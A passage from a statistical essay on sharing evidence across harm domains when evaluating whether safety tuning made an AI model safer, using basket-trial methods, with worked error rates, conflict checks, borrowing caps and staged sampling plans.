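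4. A verdict of "safer" requires a posterior mean of at least 1.645/√13.66 = 0.445. The posterior mean varies between repeated evaluations with a standard deviation of 0.26, so it reaches 0.445 about 65% of the time.

If tuning raises the seventh domain's unsafe rate from 1% to 1.5%, the evaluator still declares the domain improved about 48% of the time. If tuning doubles the rate to 2%, the evaluator makes this error 33% of the time. The seventh domain produces too few unsafe responses for a simple check to detect the difference reliably.

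These calculations use the normal approximation, which is rough for such small counts, but the problem also occurs with continuous outcomes. Zheng and colleagues sized one such simulated trial for seven identical subgroups of about nine patients each. If the drug failed in one of those subgroups, the same calculation gives a false positive rate of 66%. Correcting the formula for correlated gaps between domains gives a size of about 765 cases per model, but the error rate is still 61%.

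Extra cases in the seventh domain help little if the borrowing stays the same. With 3,828 cases per model, as many as the domain would need on its own, the evaluator still declares the domain improved 39% of the time, and with 10,000 cases it does so 25% of the time. The prior keeps pulling the estimate upwards, and as precision grows, a smaller estimate is enough for a verdict of "safer".

The exception also lowers the chance of detecting the improvement in each of the other six domains, from about 81% to 71%, because they borrow evidence from it. If tuning instead works in only one of the seven domains, the evaluator detects that improvement 8% of the time.

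Higher weights reduce the damage. In the table below, the evaluator uses the same weight for every pair of domains, both to choose the evaluation sizes and to analyse the results. The last two columns show how often the evaluator declares the seventh domain improved.

| w | Cases per model in each domain | Tuning has no effect | Unsafe rate rises to 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 600 | 65% | 48% |
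| 0.05 | about 1,560 | 35% | 6% |
| 0.1 | about 2,410 | 17% | 0.6% |
| 0.3 | about 3,300 | 8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | about 3,670 | 6% | under 0.1% |
| No borrowing | about 3,830 | 5% | under 0.1% |

A weight of 0.05 prevents most of the false verdicts when tuning makes a domain worse, but about a third of the domains where tuning does nothing still pass.

### A test of wrong weights

Zheng and colleagues tested their method with wrong weights and describe it as reasonably robust. They took two of their simulated seven-subgroup trials, kept the planned sizes, and analysed the results with every weight set to 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5.

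In one trial, the drug's effects ranged from strong benefit to harm, and the planned weights ranged from 0.037 to 0.591. Setting every weight to 0.1 caused too much borrowing for 17 of the 21 pairs of subgroups, but the trial's conclusions changed little. The share of simulated trials that found the drug effective fell from 91.5% to 88.8% in the subgroup with the largest benefit, and from 30.2% to 25.6% in one with a smaller benefit. In the three subgroups that the drug harmed, at most 0.2% of simulated trials found it effective.

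In the other trial, the drug had no effect in any subgroup. The planned weights were all 0, so the three alternative weights meant less borrowing than planned. The false positive rate stayed between 2.5% and 4.8%, and the main drawback was that many subgroups ended without a conclusion.

Neither trial resembles the one-exception case. In the first, the outcome scale required so much precision that the other six subgroups could supply only about 12% of it, even at a weight of 0.1. In the second, no subgroup had a benefit that could distort the others' results. The test therefore supports the method when borrowing is light, but gives little information about a design that gets most of its evidence from other domains.

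### How other methods handle an exception

Methods that adjust the amount of sharing based on the results also make this mistake, though usually less often. Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials*, simulated trials with five subgroups of 13 patients and no control group. The response rate was 15% in subgroups where the drug didn't work and 45% where it did. They set each method's threshold to give a false positive rate of about 10% per subgroup when the drug worked in no subgroup.

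The table shows each method's results when the drug worked in four subgroups but not the fifth. The hierarchical model, Bayesian model averaging and EXNEX were described earlier. The calibrated hierarchical model sets the strength of sharing according to how much the subgroups' results differ. The modified EXNEX model first excludes any subgroup whose observed response rate is too far from all the others, then bases the starting probability of sharing on how similar the remaining results are.

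| Method | False positives in the fifth subgroup | Power in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Separate analysis | 10.1% | 88.0% |
| Hierarchical model | 42.1% | 96.3% |
| Bayesian model averaging | 24.0% | 94.7% |
| Calibrated hierarchical model | 16.7% | 88.0% |
| EXNEX | 16.1% | 91.3% |
| Modified EXNEX, strictest setting | 11.2% | 89.4% |

The hierarchical model gained about 8 percentage points of power, but its false positive rate quadrupled. The strictest modified EXNEX model let a subgroup share evidence only if another had exactly the same observed response rate. This avoided nearly all the extra false positives but reduced the power gain to 1.4 points. The calibrated model did worst here, with more false positives than separate analysis and no extra power.

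A false positive is more likely when the exception has little data of its own. Daniells and colleagues repeated the simulations with unequal subgroups of 7 to 20 patients. The hierarchical model's false positive rate was 51% when the exception was the smallest subgroup, compared with 33% when it was the largest. For EXNEX, the rates were 28% and 17%. In a safety evaluation, a domain with few unsafe responses is the equivalent of a small subgroup, however many cases it has.

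Two other comparisons showed similar trade-offs. In *Response rate estimation in single-stage basket trials*, the plain hierarchical model gave the most accurate estimates when six groups of patients had similar response rates. When the rates varied more, its estimates were noticeably biased, even with 100 patients per group. *A Bayesian predictive framework for adaptive interim-analysis timing with robust borrowing* tested a commensurate prior that borrowed from an earlier trial. When the earlier trial had been too favourable, this prior produced fewer false positives than a conventional informative prior, but in several settings it still produced more than a design without borrowing. A more robust version, which reduces borrowing when the results conflict, brought the false-positive rate close to that of the design without borrowing.

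### Why no design is best in every scenario

An evaluator could try to choose the amount of borrowing by optimisation, but first has to decide what to optimise. In their August 2026 study, Sauer and colleagues compared twelve utility functions, which are formulas that score a design by its power and its errors. There were four basic formulas. One rewarded finding at least one subgroup where the treatment worked, another rewarded the expected number of correct decisions, and two subtracted error rates from power. Each had three versions:

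- one scored the design in a single scenario, in which the treatment worked in about half the subgroups
- one averaged the score over all the scenarios considered
- one also averaged over scenarios, but added a heavy penalty if any subgroup's false positive rate reached 20% in any of them

They used these functions to tune one borrowing method for seven sets of scenarios, with 3 to 20 subgroups. Even for a trial with three subgroups of 24 patients, the best settings ranged from no borrowing to an amount they judged too liberal. Two of the four functions that used only one scenario often produced too many errors in the others. The versions with the penalty were usually the most reliable compromise.

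In the running example, with one ineffective domain among seven, the false positive rate is 65% at w = 0, 35% at w = 0.05 and 17% at w = 0.1. The 20% limit would rule out the first two designs but not the third.

Borrowing was least useful in the two largest sets of scenarios, one with nine subgroups of 23 patients and the other with 20 subgroups of 24. The tuning switched borrowing off entirely for both. One of the two used response rates of 1% and 10%, the closest in the study to the rates in a safety evaluation. Sauer and colleagues explain that their borrowing method does not limit the total amount of shared evidence, so other subgroups can "overwhelm" a subgroup's own results. A method with such a limit might still have been useful. They studied only trials without a control group.

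Their mathematical counterexample shows why better tuning cannot solve the problem completely. The goal in the example is to test whether a treatment works in at least one of two subgroups. If it can work only in the first, the most powerful test uses only the first subgroup's results. If it works equally well in both, the most powerful test pools them. No test can be best in every scenario, because it would have to match both of these tests, and they give different verdicts on some of the same results.

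We can calculate the error rates for two domains, each with enough cases for an 80% chance of detecting the target effect on its own. Both tests below have a 5% false positive rate when tuning works in neither domain.

| Where tuning works | Power using the first domain only | Power using pooled results |
|---|---|---|
| Both domains | 80% | 97% |
| First domain only | 80% | 55% |

### Should the error limit hold in every scenario?

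Some statisticians want the false positive rate to stay below a fixed limit whatever the truth is, while others think this standard makes borrowing pointless. Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth proved in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* (2019) that a trial cannot gain power by borrowing from an earlier trial if it has to meet such a strict limit.

They argue that the earlier results are already fixed, so any rule for combining them with new results is in effect a rule about the new results alone. For many common comparisons, the standard test has the highest power of any rule that stays within the limit. This remains true even if the borrowing method automatically discounts earlier results that conflict with the new ones.

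They give the example of a trial that treats 40 children and aims to show a response rate above 20%. With a 5% limit on false positives, the standard test requires at least 13 children to respond. Good results in adults could lower that number, but the false positive rate would then exceed the limit. Tightening the threshold to bring the rate back within 5% raises the requirement to 13 again.

The same conclusion holds for domains tested at the same time, whose results are not yet fixed, if the verdict is on a single domain and the cases are independent. For any true effects in the other six domains, we can average over all the results those domains might produce, which leaves a rule that depends only on the seventh domain's results. If that rule meets the 5% limit, it can't have more power than the standard test. The counterexample from Sauer and colleagues doesn't contradict this, because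 it concerns whether the treatment works anywhere. When the limit has to hold in every subgroup, they too recommend testing without borrowing.

In the running example, the evaluator would have to raise the probability threshold from 0.95 to about 0.9998 to bring the seventh domain's false positive rate down from 65% to 5%. If tuning worked in all seven domains, the chance of detecting the improvement in each would then fall from 81% to 12%. Analyzing each domain separately, with only its own 600 cases per model, would give a 25% chance. Even the higher threshold would not guarantee a 5% rate, because a larger improvement in the other six domains would raise the false positive rate again.

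Researchers who want to borrow evidence therefore have to accept more false positives in some scenarios. *Bayesian methods*, a paper about the planned analysis of a sepsis trial called TIGRIS, acknowledges that the analysis, which uses a favourable prior from an earlier trial, will have a more than 5% chance of wrongly finding a benefit. *Using Bayesian Statistics in Confirmatory Clinical Trials in the Regulatory Setting* (2023) says that regulators should decide case by case how far to relax the limit on false positives, depending mainly on their confidence in the earlier evidence.

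Two papers take intermediate positions. *Robust incorporation of historical information with known type I error rate inflation* (Calderazzo and Kopp-Schneider, 2022) ties the extra error directly to the amount of borrowing and sets an upper bound on it. *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs* (2025), by the same two statisticians and two colleagues, links the permitted error rate to the observed conflict between the earlier evidence and the new results.

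Friede and Röver (2026), in *Discussion on "Principled type I error rate inflation"*, object to judging a Bayesian design by its error rate at one fixed value of the truth. The model that justifies borrowing assumes that the earlier results and the true value are closely related. Fixing both independently can produce a combination that is almost impossible under the model, so a high error rate there is not necessarily a concern. They argue that Bayesian probabilities are well calibrated on average over the prior, and that a researcher who doubts the model should change it instead of adjusting the threshold. They also cite draft guidance from January 2026 in which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts that interpreting posterior probabilities directly can be appropriate in such designs.

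The same method can look dangerous or attractive depending on which of these standards is used. Daniells and colleagues also ran 20,000 simulations in which they drew each subgroup's true response rate at random. The hierarchical model's false positive rate averaged 5.0% in these simulations, although its error rate was 42% in the one-exception scenario. It classified all five subgroups correctly in 63% of simulations, compared with 58% for separate analysis. The average was low partly because many of the ineffective subgroups had response rates well below 15%, which made them easier to recognise.

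For a safety evaluation, averaging over plausible scenarios is reasonable only if the scenarios include exceptions about as often as they really occur. The prior for w = 0 gives the one-exception case a probability of only about 0.2%, so an average based on that prior hardly counts it. But if effects vary around an average of 0.698 as much as the limited data on harm categories suggested, tuning makes roughly 18% of domains worse, and an evaluator who used w = 0 would declare nearly half of these worse domains improved. The solution, in Friede and Röver's terms, is to change the model, which here means using a higher weight and many more cases.

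Even a realistic average gives every mistake the same weight. Compared with no borrowing, full borrowing saves about 6,460 graded responses per domain, counting both models. Suppose tuning raises the unsafe rate from 1% to 1.5% in one domain out of 50. With full borrowing, the evaluator would then declare a worsened domain improved about once in every 100 domains tested, saving roughly 670,000 graded responses per mistake. That saving might justify a mistake about mild profanity, but hardly one about help with chemical weapons.

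A strict limit makes more sense for domains where missing a regression would have serious consequences. The evaluator can test such a domain with the full 3,830 cases per model and base the verdict only on its own results, which keeps the false positive rate at about 5% regardless of the results in other domains. Those cases can still be used as evidence for other domains.

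## Detecting false borrowing

An evaluator who shares evidence among seven domains wants the results to reveal any domain that doesn't belong with the rest. Statisticians have several checks for this, but they work poorly when borrowing has most reduced the number of cases needed. In the running example, with w = 0 and about 600 cases per model in each domain, the most direct check has only about a 19% chance of detecting a domain where tuning does nothing.

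### Comparing a domain with its prior

Statisticians call a clash between new results and the prior a prior-data conflict. In the model of Zheng and colleagues, the prior for each domain comes from the other domains, so the evaluator can test for a conflict by comparing the domain's own estimate with that prior:

$$z_k=\frac{\hat\theta_k-\sum_q p_{qk}\lambda_q}{\sqrt{s_k^2+\sum_q p_{qk}^2\,\xi_{qk}^2}}$$

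Here θ̂_k is the effect estimated from domain k's own cases and s_k² is its variance. The two sums are the mean and variance of the borrowed prior. If the prior is right, z_k falls outside ±1.96 in 5% of evaluations.

This is the simplest case of a check that Evans and Moshonov published in 2006. As *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* (2015) explains, their method calculates the probability, under the prior, of a result at least as improbable as the one observed. With normal distributions, that probability is the ordinary two-sided p-value for z_k. *Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief* (2026) applies the same check to a problem in particle physics and notes that, as data accumulate, the result comes to depend only on how far out in the prior the true value lies. Six unsafe responses per model are far too few for this to hold.

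Suppose tuning halves the unsafe rate in six domains and has no effect in the seventh. The check is most likely to detect this if we count only sampling error and ignore the small real gap that w = 0 allows between domains. The seventh domain's estimate has a variance of 0.339 and the average of the other six has a variance of 0.084, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.65. The expected difference is 0.698, or about 1.07 standard deviations. The observed difference would exceed the limit of 1.96 standard deviations about 19% of the time.

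A tuned model that improved would give about three unsafe responses in the seventh domain, and one that didn't would give about six. But by chance, a model that didn't improve would give three or fewer about 15% of the time, and one that did would give six or more about 8% of the time.

If all seven domains are tested and tuning works equally well everywhere, there is about a 30% chance that at least one domain fails the check. *Conflict diagnostics for evidence synthesis in a multiple testing framework* (2017) adjusts its conflict tests for this. The simplest adjustment divides the 5% significance level by seven, which raises the limit from 1.96 to 2.69 and cuts the chance of detecting the exception to about 5%. An evaluator who looks only for domains that do worse than the others can use a one-sided test, which detects the exception 28% of the time without an adjustment and 8% with one.

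Even withholding the verdict from every domain that fails the check would therefore prevent few mistakes. Without the adjustment, it would reduce the chance of wrongly declaring an improvement in the seventh domain from 65% to about 53%.

### Why saving cases hides the mistake

To detect the exception 80% of the time, the two-sided check needs about 4,060 cases per model in every domain, more than the 3,830 each would need without borrowing. Allowing for the small gap built into w = 0 raises the number to about 4,500. Adjusting for seven tests, but not the gap, raises it to about 6,460. A one-sided check without an adjustment needs about 3,200, which still cancels four-fifths of the reduction from borrowing.

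These numbers are close to the full size because the evaluator has to distinguish an effect of 0.698 from an effect of 0 in both cases, whether giving a domain its own verdict or checking that it belongs with six domains that improved by 0.698. Borrowing saves cases by assuming that the domain resembles the others, but the evaluator would need those cases to find out whether the assumption is wrong.

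The totals lead to the same conclusion. At w = 0, the seven domains together have about 4,200 cases per model, only slightly more than one domain needs on its own. That is enough to judge the average effect of tuning, but not any part of it separately.

Testing the baseline and the tuned model on the same cases improves detection, provided that the evaluator doesn't use the gain to run fewer cases. If the baseline shares half of the tuned model's failures, using 600 shared cases per domain raises the chance of detection from 19% to about 31%.

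### Other ways to compare domains

An evaluator who uses a more complicated model can leave one domain out and predict it from the rest. Presanis, Ohlssen and colleagues (2013), in *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis*, describe a version by Marshall and Spiegelhalter called node-splitting. For a safety evaluation it has four steps:

1. Analyse the domain's own results with a flat prior, and draw a possible value of its safety effect.
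2. Analyse only the other domains, and draw a predicted effect for the one left out.
3. Subtract the first value from the second. Repeat this many times and find the share c of differences that are at or below zero.
4. Calculate the conflict p-value, which is twice the smaller of c and 1 − c. A small value means conflict.

With normal distributions and fixed weights, node-splitting gives the same answer as z_k, but it also works with raw counts and with crossed models of categories and languages. If the seventh domain's counts are exactly as expected, the p-value is about 0.29, which is too large to raise concern. Leaving the domain out matters because a domain that helped form the prediction will look closer to that prediction than it should. Presanis and colleagues explain that checks which use the same data twice in this way tend to miss conflicts.

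Small counts make the domain's own distribution skewed, and *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* (2025) suggests that a one-sided p-value may be more suitable then. It also notes that node-splitting can locate a conflict but doesn't describe it well. A low p-value could come from a real difference in the effect of tuning or from a grader that makes more mistakes in that domain, so someone should read the responses before concluding that the effect differs.

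The evaluator can use the Hellinger distance to set weights, and also to compare the separate posteriors of two domains after testing. In the running example, the expected distance between an improved domain and the exception is 0.38, but two identical domains would be further apart than that about 43% of the time. To limit false alarms to 5%, the evaluator would have to ignore distances below 0.79, and would then detect the difference between these two domains only about 12% of the time. This detection rate is lower than the 19% for z_k because the Hellinger comparison uses one other domain instead of six.

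Zheng and Wason's original model uses the distance to reduce borrowing automatically, and in simulations this worked better in larger subgroups. In one scenario of *Borrowing of information across patient subgroups in a basket trial*, the treatment worked in four subgroups and failed in two, one with 10 patients and one with 20. When each subgroup was analyzed separately, the false positive rates were 0.77% in the smaller of these two and 0.08% in the larger. Zheng and Wason's model roughly doubled both, to 1.55% and 0.17%. A standard hierarchical model gave the same 1.55% in the smaller subgroup but 0.80% in the larger one. Their model did better in the larger subgroup because there was enough data there to show that the other subgroups were a poor match.

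### Monitoring exchangeability

*Bayesian basket trial design with exchangeability monitoring* (Hobbs and Landin, 2018) proposes using a trial's interim analyses to estimate which subgroups can share evidence, and demonstrates the method on the vemurafenib trial. *Analyzing Basket Trials under Multisource Exchangeability Assumptions* (Kane, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives the formulas and free software.

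The model treats every pair of subgroups as either exchangeable, meaning they have the same response rate, or unrelated. Seven subgroups form 21 pairs, which gives about 2.1 million possible patterns. As in similarity-weighted sharing, the software adds up the probabilities of all the patterns in which a given pair is exchangeable. By default, each pair starts with a 50% probability of being exchangeable.

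Suppose two domains have the same baseline rate, and the tuned model gives 3 unsafe responses in 600 cases in one and 6 in 600 in the other, as expected if tuning worked only in the first. For this pair, the formula of Kane and colleagues raises the probability that the domains are exchangeable from 50% to about 93%. With 20 and 40 unsafe responses in 4,000 cases each, the probability is still about 65%.

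This happens because the alternative to "exactly the same rate" is "any two rates between 0% and 100%". Rates of 0.5% and 1% are very close on that scale, even though the difference matters to the evaluator. A high exchangeability probability under the default settings is therefore not good evidence that two domains have the same rate. Liu and colleagues cite a recommendation to set each pair's prior probability of exchangeability between 10% and 30% instead. Starting at 10% would lower the 93% to about 59%. An evaluator could also replace the roughly uniform prior on rates with one concentrated on the rates that safety-tuned models have.

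### Which mistakes remain detectable

The checks work better when tuning makes a domain much worse. The table shows the two-sided check on z_k for a seventh domain with a baseline rate of 1% and about 600 cases per model, without adjusting for multiple tests.

| Tuned model's unsafe rate in the seventh domain | Check detects the conflict | Evaluator declares improvement and the check finds nothing |
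|---|---|---|
| 1% (no effect) | 19% | 53% |
| 1.5% | 45% | 27% |
| 2% | 67% | 12% |
| 3% | 90% | 2% |

The check is reliable only when tuning multiplies the unsafe rate by at least about 2.5. It will probably catch a disastrous increase, but a domain can easily pass even if tuning failed there or raised the unsafe rate by half.

Reversals are easier to detect in domains with high unsafe rates, because each case provides more information. If tuning raises the rate from 10% to 15% in a domain with 600 cases per model, the check detects it 93% of the time. But at w = 0 the sample-size equations assign such a domain only about 62 cases, and the chance of detection falls to 46%, almost the same as for a rise from 1% to 1.5%. Setting the same minimum size for every domain is a reasonable precaution, since it adds only about 540 cases per model in this one.

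Checking one domain at a time is less likely to detect a departure when several domains share it. If tuning fails in three of the seven domains, each of the three borrows partly from the other two, so its prior is less optimistic and conflicts less with its own results. The chance of detecting any particular one falls from 19% to about 11%. Comparing the average of the three with the average of the other four has a 30% chance of detecting the difference.

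This comparison improves quickly with more domains if each keeps a reasonable minimum size. If tuning works in ten chat domains but not in ten domains with tools, and each domain has 1,000 cases per model, comparing the two averages detects the difference 87% of the time. If only one of the 20 domains were an exception, its own check would detect it only 32% of the time. Without a minimum size, the equations at w = 0 would give each domain about 200 cases, and the comparison would detect the difference between the two groups only 28% of the time.

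The evaluator has to choose the groups in advance, because seven domains can be split into two groups in 63 ways and testing every split would produce many false alarms. Language families, tool settings and broad types of harm are natural choices. The partition method of Liu and colleagues can search for groups without predefined ones, but it shares unsafe rates instead of effects and has the same difficulty with rare responses.

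### Reporting verdicts with and without borrowing

If the checks often miss an exception, readers at least need to see how much each verdict depends on other domains. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance, says that repeating the analysis with a minimally informative prior often helps to show how sensitive the results are. For two domains in the running example, with the other domains exactly on target, the two analyses give:

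| | Improved domain (6 unsafe responses, then 3) | Exception (6, then 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of improvement, own results only | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Probability of improvement, with borrowing | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Share of the precision borrowed | 84% | 78% |

With borrowing, the two domains look almost identical. The first row distinguishes them, but three unsafe responses are little evidence. The evaluator also can't reject every verdict that depends on borrowing. At 600 cases, an improved domain reaches 0.95 on its own results only about a quarter of the time, so most correct verdicts depend on borrowing too.

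An evaluator should also report where the borrowed evidence came from. *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026) reviews measures of borrowing and distinguishes the overall amount from the amount supplied by each source. In the earlier fraud example, 86% of the borrowed prior came from phishing and 14% from weapons. A reader who doubts that phishing resembles fraud would then know to question the fraud verdict.

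In its guidance, the FDA also asks drug companies to simulate conflicts before the trial starts, over a range of treatment effects that includes no effect in the target population. For a safety evaluation, that means publishing the 65% false improvement rate alongside the 84% saving. Because checks made afterwards are so weak, readers may learn more from this simulation than from a list of domains that passed.

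### Fully sized check domains

The most dependable remedy is to test a few check domains on the full 3,830 cases per model and judge each only by its own results, the same treatment as domains where missing a regression would be serious. Each check domain adds about 6,460 graded responses. If two of the seven domains are check domains, the total rises from about 8,400 to 21,300, still 60% less than testing all seven fully.

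A check domain provides less evidence about the other domains. If tuning has no effect in the check domain, comparing its estimate with the average of six ordinary domains detects the conflict only 47% of the time, because the ordinary domains are small and their average is uncertain. The check domain's own verdict is an imperfect substitute for this comparison. Even if tuning reaches the target everywhere, a check domain has a 20% chance of being judged not to have improved by the target amount, so there is a 36% chance that at least one of two check domains gets that verdict. The evaluator should decide beforehand what to do in that case. A sensible rule would be to add cases to the ordinary domains before giving them any verdict.

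The choice of check domains matters more than their number. If one of seven domains is an exception and the evaluator picks two at random, the chance of including it is 29%. A better choice is the domains where the effect of tuning is least likely to carry over, such as misinformation, a language with little training data, or a tool setting the evaluator has grouped with chat. If tuning works there, the case for sharing evidence among the more ordinary domains is stronger, though one of them could still be an unexpected exception.

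With many domains, some randomly chosen check domains are worth adding, because experts may not know which domains are exceptions. If five of 50 domains are exceptions, ten check domains chosen at random have a 69% chance of including at least one.

### Priors with heavy tails

Another remedy is a prior that borrows less when the results conflict with it. Zhou and Ji recommend distributions with heavier tails than the normal, such as the t distribution, because these pull an extreme subgroup towards the average, but not too far.

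The difference lies in how the pull changes with distance. Let d be the distance between a possible effect and the centre of the prior. For a normal prior with variance V, and for a t prior with f degrees of freedom and scale τ, the pull towards the centre is

$$\text{normal: }\frac{d}{V}\qquad\qquad t\text{: }\frac{(f+1)\,d}{f\tau^2+d^2}$$

The normal prior's pull on a domain's effect grows without limit as the effect's distance d from the prior's center increases. With the t prior, the pull grows only until d reaches τ√f and then weakens, so the prior has little influence on a domain whose effect is very different.

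The commensurate prior originally allowed contradictory results to reduce borrowing. Zheng and colleagues replaced its mixture of t distributions with a single normal distribution, under which no result, however contradictory, can reduce the borrowing. Whitehead and colleagues make the same simplification but acknowledge that a fully Bayesian analysis would keep the full distribution.

Restoring the t distributions in the analysis wouldn't help at w = 0. The high-precision component, Gamma(54, 3), gives a t distribution with 108 degrees of freedom, which is nearly normal. Its pull starts to weaken only when two domains' odds ratios differ by a factor of almost 12. The other component provides the protection against false borrowing, so the evaluator has to leave some probability that the domain is unrelated to the rest.

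We can see how much this helps by giving the seventh domain a mixture of the usual borrowed prior and a wide prior with a variance of 11 around the same centre. The results change the odds that the borrowed prior applies:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{\text{density of }\hat\theta_k\text{ under the borrowed prior}}{\text{density of }\hat\theta_k\text{ under the wide prior}}$$

Suppose the borrowed prior starts with a probability of 90%. If the baseline gives 6 unsafe responses and the tuned model gives 18, that probability falls to 26%, and the domain borrows little. With 12 from the tuned model, the probability falls only to 77%. With 6, it rises to 96%, because that result is unsurprising under the borrowed prior, while the wide prior spreads its probability over many extreme effects. The domain is still declared improved, with a probability of 0.96.

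A lower starting probability gives more protection but reduces the chance of detecting real improvements. These calculations keep 600 cases per model in each domain and are rounded to the nearest 5 percentage points:

| Starting probability of the borrowed prior | False improvement verdict where tuning does nothing | Real improvement detected when tuning works everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 65% | 80% |
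| 90% | 45% | 75% |
| 50% | 20% | 50% |
| 0% (no borrowing) | 5% | 25% |

Starting at 90% is worthwhile because it reduces error by 20 points and power by only about 5. If the evaluator started at 50%, they would need many more cases to recover the lost power, and would have to find the number by simulation because the borrowed precision is no longer fixed.

Mixtures in medical trials have the same weakness. *WOW* (2025) gives an example in which a trial's own data showed no significant treatment effect (p = 0.105). Three existing mixture methods, two of which adjust their weights to the data, all borrowed from a historical control group that visibly differed from the trial's own controls. With each method, the result became significant at the usual 0.05 level.

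### Evidence from earlier model versions

An evaluator can also look for exceptions in existing results. If a domain responded poorly to tuning in several earlier versions of the model, the gap may be detectable in the combined results even though each round was too small to reveal it alone. In the running example, about seven rounds of 600 cases per model would give the two-sided check an 80% chance of detecting a domain where tuning never works.

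This requires the same domain to be the exception each time. Each round also needs separate cases, because a few unusual prompts reused seven times could produce the same gap repeatedly. The cases must be new to the developers, who may have trained the model on earlier failures. The evaluator can raise the weights of a domain with a poor record or make it a check domain in the next round. A good record is less useful for a newly added harm category or a new tuning method, where false borrowing is also hardest to rule out.

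## Spending the budget in stages, and other ways to allocate it

Planners of a clinical trial have to choose sample sizes early because recruiting patients can take years. An evaluator can often run and grade new cases within hours, so they can spend part of the budget and use the results to decide where the rest should go. A wrong guess about similarity then does less harm. But each decision based on early results adds another chance of reaching a false verdict by luck.

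### Limiting how much a domain can borrow

The simplest safeguard is to cap how much of the precision behind any verdict can come from other domains. In the running example, a verdict requires a precision of about 12.7. If a domain may borrow at most half of that, its own cases have to supply the other 6.34, which takes about 1,915 cases per model. To enforce the cap, the evaluator widens the borrowed prior until its precision is no higher than 6.34.

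The table shows the effect of different caps with seven domains and w = 0. The last two columns show how often the evaluator declares the seventh domain improved when tuning improves only the other six.

| Most that a domain may borrow | Cases per model in each domain | Tuning has no effect | Unsafe rate rises to 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 3,830 | 5% | under 0.1% |
| A quarter | about 2,870 | 11% | 0.2% |
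| Half | about 1,915 | 26% | 2% |
| Three quarters | about 960 | 56% | 26% |
| No cap | about 600 | 65% | 48% |

Capping at half still saves half the cases. It nearly removes the risk of approving a domain that tuning made worse. However, a domain where tuning did nothing passes about a quarter of the time.

The cap on borrowed precision should be a fixed amount, not a share of the domain's own final precision. A domain where tuning fails produces more unsafe responses than planned, which makes its own estimate more precise. If it could borrow one unit of precision for each unit of its own, it could borrow 9.5 units instead of 6.34, and the evaluator would declare it improved 44% of the time.

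A cap of half changes nothing at higher weights. At w = 0.1, 63% of the precision under the published formula already comes from the domain's own cases. The cap protects evaluators who set their weights close to 0.

### A plan in two stages

A staged plan for the seven domains could combine this cap with cautious starting weights:

1. Run 1,000 cases per model in every domain. Start with a weight of about 0.3 for every pair, so that each domain relies almost entirely on its own results.
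2. Give an early verdict to any domain whose own results already put the probability of either verdict at 0.99 or more.
3. Compare each remaining domain with the average of the other six. If the odds ratios are within a factor of 2, lower that domain's weights to 0. Otherwise let it borrow nothing.
4. Run more cases in the domains that are still open, up to 1,915 per model where the domain borrows and 3,830 where it does not.
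5. Give the remaining verdicts, with borrowed precision capped at 6.34.

Check domains stay outside this plan and get their full 3,830 cases.

If tuning reaches the target in every domain, the plan detects the improvement about 85% of the time and uses an average of about 2,030 cases per model in each domain, 47% fewer than testing every domain fully. If tuning has no effect in one of the seven domains, the evaluator wrongly declares that domain improved about 20% of the time. These figures use the normal approximation.

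The same cap without the first look gives an error rate of 26%, so the cap provides most of the protection. After 1,000 cases, the comparison in step 3 is still so noisy that an exception passes it about half the time.

Domains can also finish at different times because some are slower to test. Zheng and colleagues suggest a "first complete, first analysed" rule for trials in which some subgroups recruit slowly, so that the slow subgroups can borrow evidence from those that have finished. In a safety evaluation, the slow domains would be those that need an expert to grade each response.

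### The danger in re-estimating weights

Step 3 follows another suggestion from Zheng and colleagues, to start with conservative weights and re-estimate them as data come in. They warn that this can inflate error rates, because the same early results are used both to set how much to borrow and to help reach the verdict. They left a method that avoids this to later work, and mention a suggestion from their journal's associate editor to treat the weights as uncertain in the Bayesian model.

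In the running example, if the evaluator kept every weight at 0.3 throughout, a domain where tuning does nothing would get a false improvement verdict about 8% of the time. Lowering the weights after a favourable comparison raises this to 20%. Such a domain usually passes the comparison because the tuned model happened to give few unsafe responses in the first 1,000 cases. The evaluator then counts those cases twice, first to give the domain a favourable prior and again as part of its own results. About 40% of the domains that pass this way get a false improvement verdict, so passing the comparison is little reassurance.

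Early decisions cause a similar problem. A domain that stops after 1,000 cases because tuning looks clearly helpful has, on average, an estimated effect of about 1.56, more than twice the true value of 0.698. Sharing this estimate with domains that are still open makes their priors too optimistic. Zheng and colleagues also point out that a trial that drops subgroups partway needs its synthesis weights recalculated so that they still sum to 1, and its stopping boundaries chosen carefully to protect the overall error rate.

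An evaluator may also want to add a domain partway through, such as when users discover a new kind of misuse. In *How to Add Baskets to an Ongoing Basket Trial with Information Borrowing*, Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2024) simulated adding a new patient subgroup to a clinical trial already under way. Borrowing information substantially improved power in the new subgroup, but it could also inflate error rates, which they reduced by recalibrating the decision thresholds.

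### Calibrating the whole plan by simulation

No simple formula gives the error rates of a plan with this many rules, so the evaluator has to simulate both stages, including the rules for early verdicts and changed weights, and adjust the thresholds until the error rates are acceptable.

The FDA describes much the same procedure in its draft guidance on Bayesian trials. It asks for success criteria at every decision point, and for simulations that cover the plausible range of assumptions, including the background rate of the outcome. It also separates the prior used in the analysis from the "design prior" used to generate the true values in the simulations, and recommends including pessimistic design priors. The FDA notes that results depend more on the analysis prior early on, when there are few data, which is a reason to keep the first stage of a safety evaluation reasonably large.

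The simulated scenarios have to include exceptions. If tuning works in none of the seven domains and each may borrow up to half, the false improvement rate is only about 2%. An evaluator who looked at that scenario alone might conclude that the 0.95 threshold was too strict and lower it. With one exception among six improved domains, the same threshold is too lenient. The next table shows the effect of raising it in the two-stage plan, for verdicts that use borrowed evidence:

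| Probability required for "safer" | Exception declared improved | Real improvement detected when tuning works everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20% | 85% |
| 0.97 | 15% | 79% |
| 0.99 | 7% | 63% |

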